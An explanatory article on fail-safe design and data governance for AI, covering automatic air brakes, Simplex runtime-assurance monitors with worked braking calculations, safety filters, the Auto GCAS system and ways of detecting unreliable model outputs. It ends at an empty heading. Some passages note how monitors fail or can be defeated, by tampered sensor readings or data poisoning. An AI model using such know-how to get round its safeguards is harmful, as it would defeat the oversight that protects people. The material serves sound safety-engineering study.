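# Fail-safe mechanisms and data governance for reducing the risks of AI systems

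## What are fail-safe design and data governance, and why does AI need both?

Fail-safe design means building a system so that a failure leads to a state in which harm is unlikely or limited. Data governance is the set of rules, responsibilities and checks that apply to data from collection to deletion. The two fields developed separately, fail-safe design mainly among engineers of physical machinery and data governance among people who keep records. AI needs both because most current AI systems learn their behaviour from data, so an error in the data can cause an error in a vehicle's steering or a patient's diagnosis. Not all of these errors are found before the system is in use. AI systems also need security controls to keep intruders away from the data and the machinery.

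### A brake that needs air to stay off

George Westinghouse's automatic air brake, a nineteenth-century design that railways still use, stops a train when the brake pipe loses air. In the simplest air brake, the locomotive sends air down a pipe to push the brake shoes against the wheels, so a burst hose leaves the train with no brakes. The Transportation Safety Board of Canada's *Backgrounder (R19C0015)* (2022) explains that in the automatic brake, compressors on the locomotive fill a pipe running the length of the train to about 90 pounds per square inch (psi), and each car stores its own air in two reservoirs. When the pressure in the pipe falls, a valve on the car feeds stored air into the brake cylinder and applies the brakes. When the pressure rises again, the brakes release. If the hoses between two cars part, the pipe empties, the drop in pressure travels along the train at 900 to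 950 feet per second, and every car uses its stored air to brake as hard as it can, even if nobody has noticed the break.

The design protects only against failures that the valves can sense, which excludes slow leaks. In July 2013 a train of crude oil stood unattended on a slope near Lac-Mégantic, Quebec. Seven hand brakes held it, along with the locomotives' separate brakes, which need air pressure to stay on. After an engine fire, firefighters shut down the only running locomotive, which cut off the air supply. According to the Transportation Safety Board of Canada's *Investigation findings in the July 2013 rail accident in Lac-Mégantic, Quebec* (2014), air then leaked from the train at about 1 psi per minute, too slowly to set off the automatic brake. The locomotive brakes weakened until the total braking force fell to about 146,000 pounds, and the train rolled away, derailed and burned.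 The lead locomotive's reset safety control might have helped, but nobody had wired it to apply the brakes when the electrical breakers opened.

### Terms for what happens after a failure

"Fail-safe" is therefore an incomplete description unless it specifies what the system is safe against. Stolte, Ackermann and colleagues (2021) found no agreed definitions in the standards, so they wrote their own in *A Taxonomy to Unify Fault Tolerance Regimes for Automotive Systems* and built this requirement into them. Their definitions start from the *safe state*, in which the system poses no unreasonable risk. In practice the system must be able to reach that state and stay in it, as a train does when it stops and keeps its brakes on.

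For a given combination of faults *f*, they assign the system a value *o(f)* of 1 if it is safe and still does its specified job, 0 if it is safe but has stopped doing the job, and −1 if it is not safe. A system is *fail-safe* for *f* when *o(f)* = 0. When *o(f)* = 1, the system is *fail-operational* if it keeps its full nominal performance and *fail-degraded* if it performs below that level, as when a damaged car engine drops into limp-home mode and the driver finishes the trip slowly. Engineers also speak of *graceful degradation*, in which a system loses functions in steps and keeps the essential ones longest. Other writers use "fail-operational" more loosely, for any system that keeps an essential function going because stopping would be dangerous. The looser sense suits AI better, since the *fallback* (the simpler controller, procedure or person that takes over when the AI is not relied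 on) can rarely do everything the model did.

The same fault can be classified differently for a component and for the system that contains it. Stolte and colleagues give the example of an electronic steering system with two motors. When motor A develops a fault and stops producing torque, its behaviour is fail-safe. The steering as a whole is fail-operational if motor B can supply all the torque the car needs, and fail-degraded if motor B can supply less than that but still enough to drive safely. Without motor B, the same shutdown would leave a moving car without steering, so whether a component's state is safe depends on the rest of the system.

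Security engineers call a system *fail-secure* if it denies access when it fails. This can conflict with fail-safe design. In a power cut, a fail-safe electric door lock opens so that people can get out, while a fail-secure lock stays shut so that nobody can get in. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) glossary defines *fail safe* as a way of ending operation that prevents damage but may still compromise security, and *fail secure* as a way that preserves the secure state but may still cause damage.

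### Safety, security and the care of data

CISA's *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025) distinguishes safety from security, two terms that overlap in ordinary speech and that much writing about AI uses loosely. The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and eight other agencies, from seven countries in all, wrote the guidance for operators of the computers and networks that control physical equipment such as pumps, valves and turbines. Safety here means physical safety: nobody dies or falls ill, and equipment and the environment stay intact. Security means the confidentiality, integrity and availability of information and information systems, so that outsiders cannot read the data, nobody can improperly alter them, and authorised users can reach them when needed. NIST's *security control* defines a security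 control as any safeguard or countermeasure that protects those three properties.

A plant can have a security failure without immediate physical harm, as when a thief copies its pump readings, and a safety failure without an intruder, as when a valve rusts shut. AI makes the two harder to separate because, as CISA warns, someone who manipulates a model or its data may be able to bypass functional safety measures.

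Data governance overlaps with security in protecting the integrity of data. CISA asks operators to know where their training data are, who can view or change them, and what vendors do with them. But security measures cannot ensure that the data are correct or representative. CISA also asks for data that represent the process well, and admits that this is difficult in industry, where old equipment produces awkward formats and the rare cases that matter most for safety are hard to capture.

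### Why learned models strain the classical approach

Stolte and colleagues say their definitions hold only when engineers have a sufficient specification of the system and a complete account of its technological limits, and when faults are discrete and distinguishable. A brake hose meets these conditions well enough. *Evolution of the IEEE P7009 Standard* (2021) was written while a working group was drafting a fail-safe standard for autonomous systems, which IEEE, the engineers' professional body, has since published as IEEE 7009 (IEEE, 2024). The paper traces failures to wear, to stress from the operating environment, and to the system's inadequate model of that environment. When the model is inadequate, every part can work as built while the system does the wrong thing, and learned systems are especially prone to this.

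AI needs both fail-safe design and data governance partly because nobody can fully specify what a learned model should do. DO-178C, the standard for airborne software, requires developers to trace each requirement to the code and back again. *Fifty Years of Specification Completeness* (2026) points out that in a neural network, the training process and the model's weights take the place of source code, and the requirements document specifies neither, so the link from requirement to behaviour becomes statistical. A network with fixed weights can be quite repeatable, although developers of large language models usually build in some randomness. The paper's further objection, that such a network need not give the same output for the same input, is therefore too sweeping. *SoK* (2026) identifies the same gap in Common Criteria, an international scheme for evaluating the security of products.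 Testers there check a list of claims one by one, but a classifier offers no such list because people discover its typical failures rather than specifying them beforehand.

The gap is a practical problem for fail-safe design because a monitor needs a condition to check. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) makes this point about runtime assurance, in which a monitor and a trusted fallback limit what an unverified controller can do. According to the paper, safety requirements for learned systems are scattered across regulations, incident reports, operating procedures and experts' unstated expectations. It proposes using large general-purpose models to draft candidate requirements, then testing the drafts with formal checks, evidence and human review. This could produce a longer and better list of conditions, but it would not show that the list is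 complete.

A wrong output can also look normal, unlike a broken hose, which causes a pressure drop that triggers the valve. When a model misreads an image, it returns a label in the same format as a correct one, sometimes with a high confidence score. Large language models can produce false statements that are fluent and plausible. According to CISA's guidance, such models almost certainly should not make safety decisions in industrial plants.

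The remaining difficulty is that the world may stop resembling the data. *From Failure to Alignment* (2026) explains it with a formula from requirements engineering:

*D*, *S* ⊨ *R*

If the assumptions about the environment (*D*) are true and the system meets its specification (*S*), then the requirements (*R*) hold. When an assumption fails, the requirements can fail too, even though the specification looks correct. The automatic brake at Lac-Mégantic relied on the assumption that a dangerous loss of air would be fast. A learned model relies on many more assumptions, which are usually implicit. The main one is that the data it receives in use resemble its training data. A difference between the two is called *distribution shift*, and something as ordinary as a change to a production process can cause it.

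### Three routes to harm

An AI system in use can do harm because its data were faulty, because it met conditions outside its operating limits (the conditions its developers designed and tested it for), or because someone interfered with it. The table lists the main measures against each cause. A runtime monitor checks the system while it operates and can trigger the fallback.

| Route to harm | Prevention | Detection | Limiting the damage |
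|---|---|---|---|
| Faulty data, such as wrong labels or readings from a broken sensor | Quality checks at collection; records of where data came from and what happened to them | Tests on independently labelled cases; comparison with another sensor | A fallback that does not use the faulty data; return to an earlier model |
| Conditions outside the operating limits | Written limits on use; training data that cover the expected conditions | A runtime monitor for unfamiliar inputs; regular measurement of accuracy | Handover to the fallback; graceful degradation |
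| Hostile interference with data, model or software | Access controls; encryption; separation of networks | Logs; anomaly detection; staged attacks by the operator's own testers | Isolation of the affected system; conventional or manual control; restoration from a trusted backup |

Real incidents can span more than one row. Data poisoning, in which an attacker places data in a training set to change a model's behaviour, is both a data fault and an attack. A quality check may miss it because the attacker designed the data to pass. Measures that limit damage, such as a fallback, can still work even if nobody knows what went wrong. But the fallback has to be independent. If the model, monitor and fallback all read the same corrupted sensor, a single fault disables all three, which engineers call a *common-cause failure*.

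### A model meets a new scanner

Suppose a hospital uses a model that marks suspicious findings on medical scans. The developers trained it on accurate, carefully labelled images, nearly all from one manufacturer's machines. Then the hospital buys a new type of scanner.

The effect depends a good deal on the model, so the hospital cannot know how its own model will behave without testing it. In *Assessing the generalisation of artificial intelligence across mammography manufacturers*, models for predicting breast density did significantly better on images from the manufacturer they were trained on than on images from others. Training on a mix of three manufacturers' images gave the best generalisation, but even the mixed model did worse on GE images than on any other test set. *Impact of tissue staining and scanner variation* compared scans of the same tissue slides from three machines, using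 eight cases from each of 14 diagnoses. Classifiers built on four pathology models lost accuracy noticeably when their training and test scans came from different machines, while classifiers built on two others, TITAN and UNI-v2, held up well. In *Generalisation of automatic tumour segmentation in histopathological whole-slide images*, the scanner hardly mattered. The average overlap between the model's outline of a tumour and the reference outline stayed between 82.9% and 84.6% across five scanners.

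A better scanner does not guarantee better results either. Photon-counting CT, a newer type of X-ray scanner, produces sharper images with less noise. *Reproducibility Before Treatment Decision Rules* reports that, on such scans, switching from standard to ultra-high-resolution reconstruction moved 54.4% of patients into a lower category of coronary artery disease. The patients' arteries had not changed, but a model whose thresholds were set using older images would be working with different measurements. *Low-Dose CT in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* cautions that a software update alone may reduce a model's sensitivity or increase its false alarms.

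Better care of the original data would not have solved the hospital's problem, because the developers could not have collected images from a machine that did not yet exist. In the first weeks, a fallback protects patients. A check on the scanner type and software version sends unfamiliar scans to a radiologist, who reads them without the model.

The radiologist's reading does not change the model, however, so a radiologist will also have to read the next scan from the new machine. Using the model there requires more data governance. The hospital or the developer has to collect and label new images, test the model on them, retrain it if necessary and revise its operating limits. Suppose instead that the original labels were wrong because experts had marked one kind of small tumour as harmless. Scans from the old machine would pass the check, the model would return ordinary-looking results,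 and no radiologist would be asked to read the scans. Tests that used the same labels would count the model's errors as correct answers.

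## How can a simple controller take over from a learned one?

In the hospital example, the fallback was a radiologist, who had time to read the scan. A vehicle heading for an obstacle may have less than a second, so the takeover has to be automatic. The usual design is the *Simplex architecture*, in which a learned controller runs the machine most of the time and a simpler controller takes over before the machine reaches a state the simpler one could not handle. *Synergistic Simplex* (Bansal, Yeghiazaryan and colleagues, 2026) credits the idea to Lui Sha, one of the paper's co-authors. It was originally meant to let engineers try out new controllers on safety-critical equipment.

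### The parts and the control cycle

Nesti, Salamini and colleagues (2025), in *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety*, describe three parts. The *high-performance controller* does the job well but comes with no guarantee of safety; here it is the learned model. The *safe controller* is simple enough for engineers to verify, and may do no more than brake to a stop. The runtime monitor applies a switching rule that determines which of the two controls the machine. Together they repeat a short cycle, often many times a second:

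1. The sensors measure the machine's state, such as its position and speed.
2. The learned controller proposes a command.
3. The monitor predicts the state that this command would produce, and checks whether the safe controller could still prevent harm from there.
4. If it could, the command goes to the motors. If not, the safe controller's command goes to them instead.

The main attraction of this arrangement is that nobody has to verify the neural network. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* recommends it for machines that use large general-purpose models, because formal verification works poorly on networks of that size. In *GURU*, Grosvenor, Zemlyansky and colleagues (2026), whose company builds such a system, find similar requirements for an independent check in nuclear, aviation and space sources. These range from a proposed rule to research papers,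 so they do not amount to a single certification scheme. The check has to be independent because a model can give wrong outputs with high confidence in conditions it has not encountered. Some monitors check the model for signs of unreliable output, but a basic Simplex monitor needs only the state of the machine.

### Why the switch has to come early

The switching rule depends on the *recoverable set*, meaning all the states from which the safe controller can still prevent harm. A machine can leave this set well before anything visibly goes wrong. For example, ordinary brakes may no longer be able to stop a car in time if it is travelling at 15 m/s and is 20 m from a wall. The monitor must therefore switch to the safe controller while the car is still inside the set, because the safe controller cannot prevent harm once the car has left it.

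Safety follows by induction if the machine starts in the recoverable set. At each step, the monitor passes the learned controller's command only if the machine will still be in the set afterwards. Otherwise, it uses the safe controller's command, which by assumption also keeps the machine in the set. The machine therefore never leaves the set, whatever commands the learned controller outputs.

A braking example shows what this requires in practice. A car approaches a stationary obstacle at *v* = 15 m/s (54 km/h), and its safe controller simply brakes. The brakes take *t* = 0.5 s to respond and then slow the car at *a* = 6 m/s². The distance it needs is:

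*vt* + *v*²/2*a* = 7.5 + 18.75 = 26.25 m

Switching at exactly 26.25 m would be enough only if the monitor checked continuously and the sensors were perfect. Suppose the monitor checks every 0.1 s, and at one check the obstacle is 27 m away. The car can still stop, so the monitor leaves the learned controller in charge, and the car holds its speed. At the next check the distance is 25.5 m. The safe controller now brakes as hard as it can, but the car still hits the obstacle at 3 m/s.

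To avoid this, the monitor has to allow for the 1.5 m that the car covers in one more cycle and for distance sensor readings that may be up to 2 m too high.

| What the engineers allow for | Switching distance |
|---|---|
| Brake delay and braking at 6 m/s² | 26.25 m |
| The same, plus one more 0.1 s cycle at constant speed | 27.75 m |
| The same, plus a 2 m sensor error | 29.75 m |
| The same, but with braking at only 4 m/s² on a wet road | 39.1 m |

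The 29.75 m figure assumes that the learned controller does not accelerate during the extra cycle. If it can accelerate at 3 m/s², the monitor needs about another 0.9 m.

Larger margins reduce performance. Suppose the learned controller normally steers around a parked van when it is 30 to 45 m ahead, with the distances spread evenly over that range. A 29.75 m threshold never interrupts this manoeuvre, but the 39.1 m threshold makes the car brake on about 60% of approaches, including those on dry days when steering around the van would have been safe.

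Varying the threshold with the conditions can reduce this drawback. Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues (2026), in *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification*, compute a recoverable set in advance for each of many ranges of conditions. While the machine runs, the monitor assembles the set that fits the current conditions and can also choose among several safe controllers. On a path-following robot, the decision took 0.028 ms on average and 4.13 ms at worst, less than 10% of the control period. A car using this method could have a threshold of 29.75 m on dry roads and 39.1 m on wet ones, if it could reliably detect whether the road was wet.

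### Handing control back

The braking car also shows why the monitor needs a different rule for returning control. If the monitor switches to braking at 29.75 m and uses the same formula to decide when to switch back, it returns control once the car has slowed to 2.5 m/s, about 4 m from the obstacle, because the formula gives a shorter switching distance at lower speeds. If the learned controller still has not detected the obstacle, it accelerates, the monitor makes the car brake again, and the car lurches forward in small steps. Each step is safe according to the calculation, but passengers would not tolerate the lurching, and the repeated switching wears out the machinery.

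The standard remedy is *hysteresis*, a stricter condition for switching back than for switching out. The monitor might return control only when the distance to the nearest obstacle is several times what the car needs to stop. Engineers can also impose a *dwell time*, a minimum period before the next switch. This also addresses the instability that can arise from alternating between two controllers, even when each is stable on its own. As Jäger and colleagues explain, a sufficient dwell time lets a disturbance die down before another switch can add to it.

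### A pendulum and a rover

Nesti and colleagues built two working systems in which software called a hypervisor divided one computer chip into two isolated parts. The neural network ran on ordinary Linux in one part. The monitor and the safe controller ran in the other, and only that part could command the motors.

Their pendulum is a rod hinged to the end of a motor-driven horizontal arm. The controller has to move the arm so that the rod stays balanced upright. Four numbers describe the state *x*: the angles of the rod and the arm, and how fast each is changing. The team estimated the recoverable set as an ellipsoid, the states for which

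*x*ᵀ*Px* < 1

where *P* is a matrix that they chose to make the ellipsoid as large as possible while still fitting inside the true set. The left-hand side works as an instability index, with 0 meaning perfectly balanced. The safe controller takes over when the index reaches 1, and the network gets control back only when it falls below 0.1. In a test, a push led the network to drive the rod towards falling. The monitor switched, the safe controller steadied the rod, and the network resumed.

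The induction's guarantee does not fully hold for this pendulum, because the monitor tests the current state and not the predicted next one. A single bad command could in principle carry the rod out of the recoverable set between checks. The team acknowledge this and explain that they left out the prediction to save computing time. They relied on the ellipsoid being a cautious estimate, and never saw the problem in their experiments. They also sampled the edge of the ellipsoid in simulation while varying the physical parameters by 5%, and found no state that the safe controller failed to recover, though they note that sampling cannot rule one out. Timing was also tight, and over 10,000 samples the slowest round trip through the network took 3.976 ms of a 4 ms control period. A late answer need not topple the rod, because the monitor switches to the safe controller if a message from the network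 is missing.

The rover's task was harder: driving down a laboratory corridor about 20 m long with two turns. The team could not write equations for everything that might appear there, so they based the monitor on distances measured by LiDAR, a laser sensor. The monitor used three zones around the rover. It capped the speed at 1.5 m/s for an obstacle in the outer zone and 1 m/s for one in the middle zone. For an obstacle in the inner zone, it stopped the rover until a person acknowledged the stop. The rover also used a camera to recognise a QR code at the end of the course, but the monitor did not use its images because distance estimates from images are less reliable.

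The zones stopped the rover without a collision when the team drove it towards a wall at close to its maximum speed of about 3 m/s. When someone threw a cardboard box in front of it, the monitor triggered a stop within its 100 ms cycle. The team also simulated an attack that doubled the network's speed commands to 2 m/s. The rover weaved more than usual and the zones slowed it several times, but it finished the course without stopping. These were demonstrations on one course and do not give a failure rate. The team kept the side zones small because larger ones would have caused many needless stops in a corridor two metres wide.

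### Correcting single commands

Simplex replaces the learned controller entirely once the threshold is reached. A *safety filter* keeps the learned controller running and changes only its unsafe commands, by as little as possible.

Many filters use a *control barrier function*, written *h*(*x*), which is positive inside the safe set and zero at its edge. In a common version the filter accepts a command only if

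*dh*/*dt* ≥ −*αh*

for some positive constant *α*. Far from the edge, *h* may fall quickly. At the edge it may not fall at all. If the learned controller's command breaks the rule, the filter searches for the closest command that satisfies it.

If we ignore the brake delay, *h* for the car can be the distance to the obstacle minus the braking distance, *v*²/12. With *α* = 0.5 per second and a speed of 15 m/s, the filter blocks acceleration once the obstacle is 48.75 m away. At 33.75 m it requires braking of at least 3 m/s², and at 18.75 m it requires the full 6 m/s². A Simplex monitor would have intervened later and braked at full force. For a controller that chooses from a list of separate actions, such as "turn left" or "wait", the equivalent device is a *shield*, which blocks or replaces any action that could lead to a state from which harm is unavoidable.

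Jäger and colleagues, arguing for their own Simplex design, list several difficulties with barrier-function filters. Constructing a valid *h* for a complicated machine with limited motors is still an open problem. The search for the closest safe command may not finish in time, and conflicting limits may leave no permissible command. Small fluctuations near the edge can also turn the correction on and off rapidly, which is called *chattering*. A Simplex monitor without hysteresis has a similar problem. A filter suits a machine that can be described by simple equations and must move smoothly, while Simplex suits one whose computer is too slow to solve an optimisation problem every cycle.

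Blending the two controllers' commands, with more weight on the safe one as danger approaches, can produce a bad command even when both original commands are good. If the learned controller steers left around a tree and the safe controller steers right, the blended command may steer straight into the tree.

A basic Simplex monitor does not need to know how the learned controller works. *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* (Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues, 2021) extended this to the fallback controller. The fallback proposes a complete sequence of commands leading to safety, and the monitor checks that sequence while the machine is running. If the check succeeds, the learned controller may take its next step and the monitor stores the sequence. If the check fails, the machine carries out the last sequence that passed. The fallback can therefore be a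 powerful controller that engineers cannot verify in advance, even another neural network. In one of the team's case studies, neural networks provably kept groups of F-16 aircraft from colliding despite sometimes issuing unsafe commands. However, the check has to finish within each control cycle, which Jäger and colleagues warn is hard to ensure on small onboard computers.

### When the danger is something the model did not see

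So far we have assumed that the monitor has the obstacle's location. In a self-driving car, the learned model usually detects the obstacles too, and it may miss one. An earlier design, Perception Simplex, gives the safety layer its own obstacle detector, a conventional LiDAR algorithm. At distance *x*, this detector is guaranteed to find any obstacle of height *y* ≥ *kx* + *b*, where *k* and *b* depend on the sensor and the algorithm. This guarantee also gives a maximum speed at which the car can always stop in time. But the safety layer has no information about lanes, so it may make an emergency stop for an object parked harmlessly beside the car's path.

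Bansal and colleagues let the safety layer use the learned model's lane boundaries. Safety standards normally prohibit this, since an error in the model could then disable the protection against that error. In their design, the car brakes for an obstacle in its own lane, eases off the accelerator for one in the next lane and ignores anything further away.

Tests in CARLA, a driving simulator, compared the new design with Perception Simplex and with the learned model alone, using ten runs for each design in each scenario. The tests imitated a missed obstacle by recording the learned model's commands on an empty road and replaying them with an obstacle present. When the obstacle was in the car's lane, the learned model alone collided in every run. The two designs with a safety layer never collided, but they never finished the route either, because each run ended once the car had made an emergency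 stop. When the obstacle was in the next lane, there were no collisions, and the learned model finished all ten runs, the new design seven and Perception Simplex one. In a separate test on another simulator, the safety layer sent information about the missed obstacle to the route planner so that it could plan again, and the car finished 29 of 39 runs.

The proof that the borrowing is harmless assumes correct lane boundaries whenever the model misses an obstacle. Bansal and colleagues allow the safety layer to use an output only if it is independent of obstacle detection, but they count two outputs as independent if neither feeds into the other. Two outputs computed from the same camera image qualify, although one bad image could make both wrong. The safety layer might then place an obstacle in the wrong lane and only ease off the accelerator, where Perception Simplex would have braked. The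 team's equations show a risk at least as high as that of Perception Simplex when both outputs are wrong. They regard this as acceptable because neither design formally guarantees safety in that situation, though a car buyer might still prefer the design that brakes.

### Safe driving that fails the mission

A monitor protects only against the harms that engineers have written into its rule. For example, a delivery vehicle can satisfy every rule about collisions and still enter a prohibited area or run out of fuel before it arrives.

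In *Mission-Level Runtime Assurance Framework for Autonomous Driving*, Tsai and Hariri (2026) tested a monitor that predicts several steps ahead before the vehicle carries out a high-level command. The monitor rejects the command if the vehicle would become unsafe or could no longer pass its checkpoints, avoid restricted areas and reach its goal on the remaining fuel. A fallback then slows the vehicle and keeps it in its lane. The researchers injected faults into the commands in a highway simulator and ran each design 108 times.

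With no protection, 44% of missions succeeded. A conventional Simplex monitor also achieved 44% and detected none of the mission faults, because it had no information about the mission. The new monitor raised success to 73% (95% confidence interval ±8 percentage points). When a network trained to drive by reinforcement learning issued the commands, success rose from 28% to 75% over 36 runs.

Looking ahead improved the success rate more than checking the right rules did. A monitor that knew the mission rules but examined only the current state detected 41% of the faults, yet it left the success rate at 44%. It usually intervened after the mission had become impossible, the same mistake as braking at 25.5 m. Predicting one step ahead gave 52% success, and four steps gave 72%. On runs without faults, the four-step monitor wrongly rejected 8% of acceptable commands. That rate rose to 11% at six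 steps and fell to 2% at eight, but these figures seem to come from only about six runs per setting, so they show little about the trend.

The fallback caused most of the remaining problems. It had activated in all 30 of the failed missions analysed, and 24 of those also involved a failure of basic driving safety. Late or missing detection contributed to only nine. A better monitor alone would not have prevented many of these failures, because the fallback could only slow down in heavy traffic.

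### What the guarantee assumes

The induction is valid, so if a protected machine causes the kind of harm its rule covers, one of the assumptions must have been wrong.

The physical model is the easiest to get wrong. If a wet road limits braking to 4 m/s², a car with a 29.75 m threshold may start braking with 26.25 m left, as planned, and still hit the obstacle at 8.7 m/s. The calculation also assumes that the obstacle is stationary, as do Bansal and colleagues. They point out that their guarantee still holds if the obstacle is moving away, as traffic on a divided highway normally does. The guarantee does not cover a car pulling out of a side road.

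The sensors have to stay within their stated error. A 2 m allowance does not protect against a reading that is 10 m too long, or against a sensor that has frozen. Bansal and colleagues assume that all sensors work and leave failures to other methods. An attacker who can change the monitor's readings can defeat the monitor in the same way.

The fallback has to work from every state in the recoverable set, which requires brakes that respond and a computer that produces its output on time. It also needs a safe state to reach, and that state depends on the location. For example, stopping is a good choice in a laboratory corridor but not on a railway crossing.

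### Aircraft that pull themselves up

The longest-running field evidence comes from fighter aircraft, where these assumptions hold unusually well. The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) takes control of a jet that is about to fly into the ground. The terrain is fixed, and the system carries a digital map of it. According to the US Air Force Research Laboratory (AFRL), the system uses GPS and this map to examine the terrain around the aircraft's current and projected positions. If it predicts a collision, it rolls the wings level and pulls up at five times the force of gravity, according to Lockheed Martin's *Auto GCAS*. It waits until the last instant, which reduces needless takeovers, and the pilot can override it.

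Airman's *Point of Recovery* (2016) describes how a student pilot lost consciousness in an F-16 during a turn at more than eight times the force of gravity. The jet fell from over three miles to below 4,400 feet. The instructor, in another jet, repeatedly called for the student to recover, with less than four seconds left before impact. The student's aircraft then rolled upright and climbed by itself.

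The programme began in the 1980s and had a working system by the early 1990s, but it halted because of an analysis of crash data. In 2003 Pete Mapes, an Air Force pilot and physician, found that the study he had received omitted flying hours, so nobody could calculate a crash rate from it. After adding them, he found that most deaths in fighter and attack aircraft came from neither combat nor mechanical faults, and that a major cause was pilots reacting too slowly to avoid the ground. According to Air Combat Command, testers then recorded 1,670 automatic pull-ups over 103 flights without a failure.

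The system entered service in late 2014. The manufacturer credits it with saving at least 13 pilots and 12 F-16s, according to JNS's *Lockheed Martin to equip Israeli F-16s with anti-crash system*. For comparison, 34 F-16s crashed into terrain between 1992 and 2004, with 24 deaths, according to an Air Force tester quoted by the trade site DefenceTalk. The US Navy also plans to install the system on its Super Hornets and Growlers, according to Aviation Week's *U.S. Navy Set To Install Auto GCAS For F/A-18E/Fs, EA-18s*.

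Auto GCAS has saved twelve aircraft, which is good evidence that a simple automatic manoeuvre can rescue a machine in real use. But this total cannot give a success rate, because it leaves out flying hours, crashes that the system failed to prevent and pull-ups that the pilot did not need. Mapes found the same defect in the earlier study. Auto GCAS also overrides trained pilots, who rarely come close to hitting the ground. A learned controller might come close to the limit far more often, and the map, the sensors and the fallback would all have to work each time.

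## How can a system tell when its model should not be relied on?

Auto GCAS can predict a crash because it carries a map of the ground. A model that reads scans or answers questions has no comparable reference, and its wrong answers cross no physical limit. Often nobody discovers them until much later. A monitor for such a model has to rely on indirect signs: whether the input is valid, whether another model or sensor agrees, how confident the model is, how unfamiliar the input looks, and whether the statistics of many inputs have changed. Each sign helps detect some failures, but none is very good for detecting a confident error on an input that looks familiar.

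### Input and output checks

An input check tests whether the data are the kind the developers designed the model for. It might check the scanner type, the image resolution, or whether a sensor's readings have stopped changing. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* proposes writing such conditions into a contract for each component, covering sensor quality, surroundings and delays. If a condition fails, the component should report "unknown" or "degraded" instead of passing on a guess as a fact. These checks are quick and easy to verify, but they cover only the conditions that someone thought to specify. For example, a range check would miss a faulty thermometer that reads 21 °C in a 35 °C room, because 21 °C is within the normal range.

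Simple checks on a model's output can also catch failures. In *Convolutional, State-Space and Transformer Liver-Tumor Segmentation Models Trained on Hepatocellular Carcinoma*, a model that outlines liver tumours produced 22 empty outlines on scans from outside its training data. Discarding these raised the average overlap with the reference outlines from 0.366 to 0.450, on a scale from 0 to 1. Discarding the cases with the lowest model confidence worked better than this only once about a fifth of cases had been removed. With 30% removed, complete failures fell from 28.8% to 7.2%.

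### Disagreement between sensors or models

Two distance sensors that are each accurate to within 2 m should never differ by more than 4 m. If they differ by 6 m, at least one is out of tolerance, but identifying which one requires a third sensor. If fog distorts both readings in the same way, comparing them won't reveal the error.

Comparing two models' answers catches errors only when the models fail on different questions. Suppose each model gets 5% of yes-or-no questions wrong. If their errors are independent, both are wrong on only 0.25% of questions, so a system that answers only when they agree makes few mistakes. If they fail on the same questions, comparing them catches nothing. Models with different designs can still make the same errors. For example, three liver-tumour models with quite different architectures failed on the same outside cases, and tumour size mattered more than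 architecture. *Complementary Vulnerabilities* (2026) applies this reasoning to a clinician and a language model, where the second reader adds safety only if it does not fail on the same cases for the same reasons.

People can measure how often models make the same mistake before relying on their agreement. *Using full agreement across multiple large language models for title-and-abstract screening* proposes that three language models sort papers for a research review, with a person deciding whenever the models disagree. Human reviewers first screen about 10–20% of the papers themselves, so they can see how often the models agree on a wrong decision and drop the method if this happens too often.

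### Confidence

A classifier usually outputs a score for each possible answer. The highest score can be read as the probability of being right only if the model is *calibrated*, meaning that 90% of the answers it gives with 90% confidence are correct. Many networks are overconfident. A common correction for a yes-or-no model divides the log-odds of each answer by a constant *T*, which developers choose using labelled cases. With *T* = 2, a confidence of 99% becomes 91%.

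This correction does not change the order of the cases, so a wrong answer that scored higher than a right one still does. Calibration also holds only on average. Of 1,000 answers that a calibrated model gives with 99% confidence, about 10 are wrong, and the score cannot separate them from the other 990, even if all the wrong answers involve the same rare tumour.

Even getting a usable confidence score from a language model is difficult. Developers can prompt the model to rate its confidence, compare several sampled answers, use the probabilities the model assigns to its words, or train a small classifier on the model's internal activity. In *Identifying Deprescribing Opportunities With Large Language Models in Older Adults*, a model recommended which drugs patients could stop taking. Its confidence never fell below 54%, even when it was wrong, and passing uncertain cases to human reviewers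 improved accuracy only marginally.

The best confidence score also varies with the task. In *When Should a Language Model Trust Itself?* (2026), a small model, Qwen-7B, checked its own answers to a set of science questions. When it answered only the 80% of questions with the highest scores, its error rate was 27.1% using this self-check and 36.9% using average word probability. But on a test of common misconceptions, a score based on total word probability beat the self-check.

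### Unfamiliar inputs

*Out-of-distribution detection* tries to identify inputs unlike the training data. One method measures how far an input's *features*, the internal numbers a network computes to describe it, are from those of the training examples. Another treats low confidence as a sign that the input is unfamiliar. *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (2025) argues that neither method measures whether the input came from a different source, and that some errors are therefore unavoidable. For example, a network can learn to separate tumours from healthy tissue without keeping information that separates two scanners. The features of a scan from a new machine can then be close to those of the training examples, while those of an unusual but valid scan from the old machine are far from them.

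Detecting unfamiliar inputs is different from detecting errors, since a model can be right about a strange image and wrong about an ordinary one. According to *Adaptive Confidence Regularization for Multimodal Failure Detection* (2026), methods tuned to detect unfamiliar inputs generally do worse at detecting the model's mistakes. A good score on one task is therefore weak evidence of how well a method does on the other.

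None of the checks described so far would catch the mislabelled small tumours in the hospital example. The images look ordinary, the model gives its answer high confidence because it learned the wrong label thoroughly, and a second model trained on the same labels would give the same answer.

### Drift over many inputs

Some changes become obvious only over a few hundred cases. Suppose the hospital's model normally marks 5% of scans as suspicious, and the hospital takes 400 scans a day. The model should mark about 20 a day, with a standard deviation of 4.4. A count of 35 or more would occur by chance on only about one day in a thousand, so somebody should investigate. Monitors can track image brightness, the model's average confidence or patients' ages in the same way.

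A drift statistic does not identify the cause of the drift. The scanner may have changed, or a clinic for high-risk patients may have opened. The statistic also takes time to accumulate, so it cannot protect the first patient whose scan goes wrong. If the model misses ten tumours and marks ten harmless spots instead, the number of findings stays the same. That number can also stay the same when the correct answers change but the images do not, for instance because doctors have revised the definition of a disease.

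To catch these errors, the hospital needs correct answers from a source independent of the model. A radiologist can re-read a random sample of scans, including those on which the model was confident. If 1% of the confident answers are wrong, a random sample of about 300 confident answers has a 95% chance of including at least one error. Rarer errors need larger samples. Re-reading won't reveal an error if the radiologist makes the same mistake that is in the original labels.

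### Rare failures and false alarms

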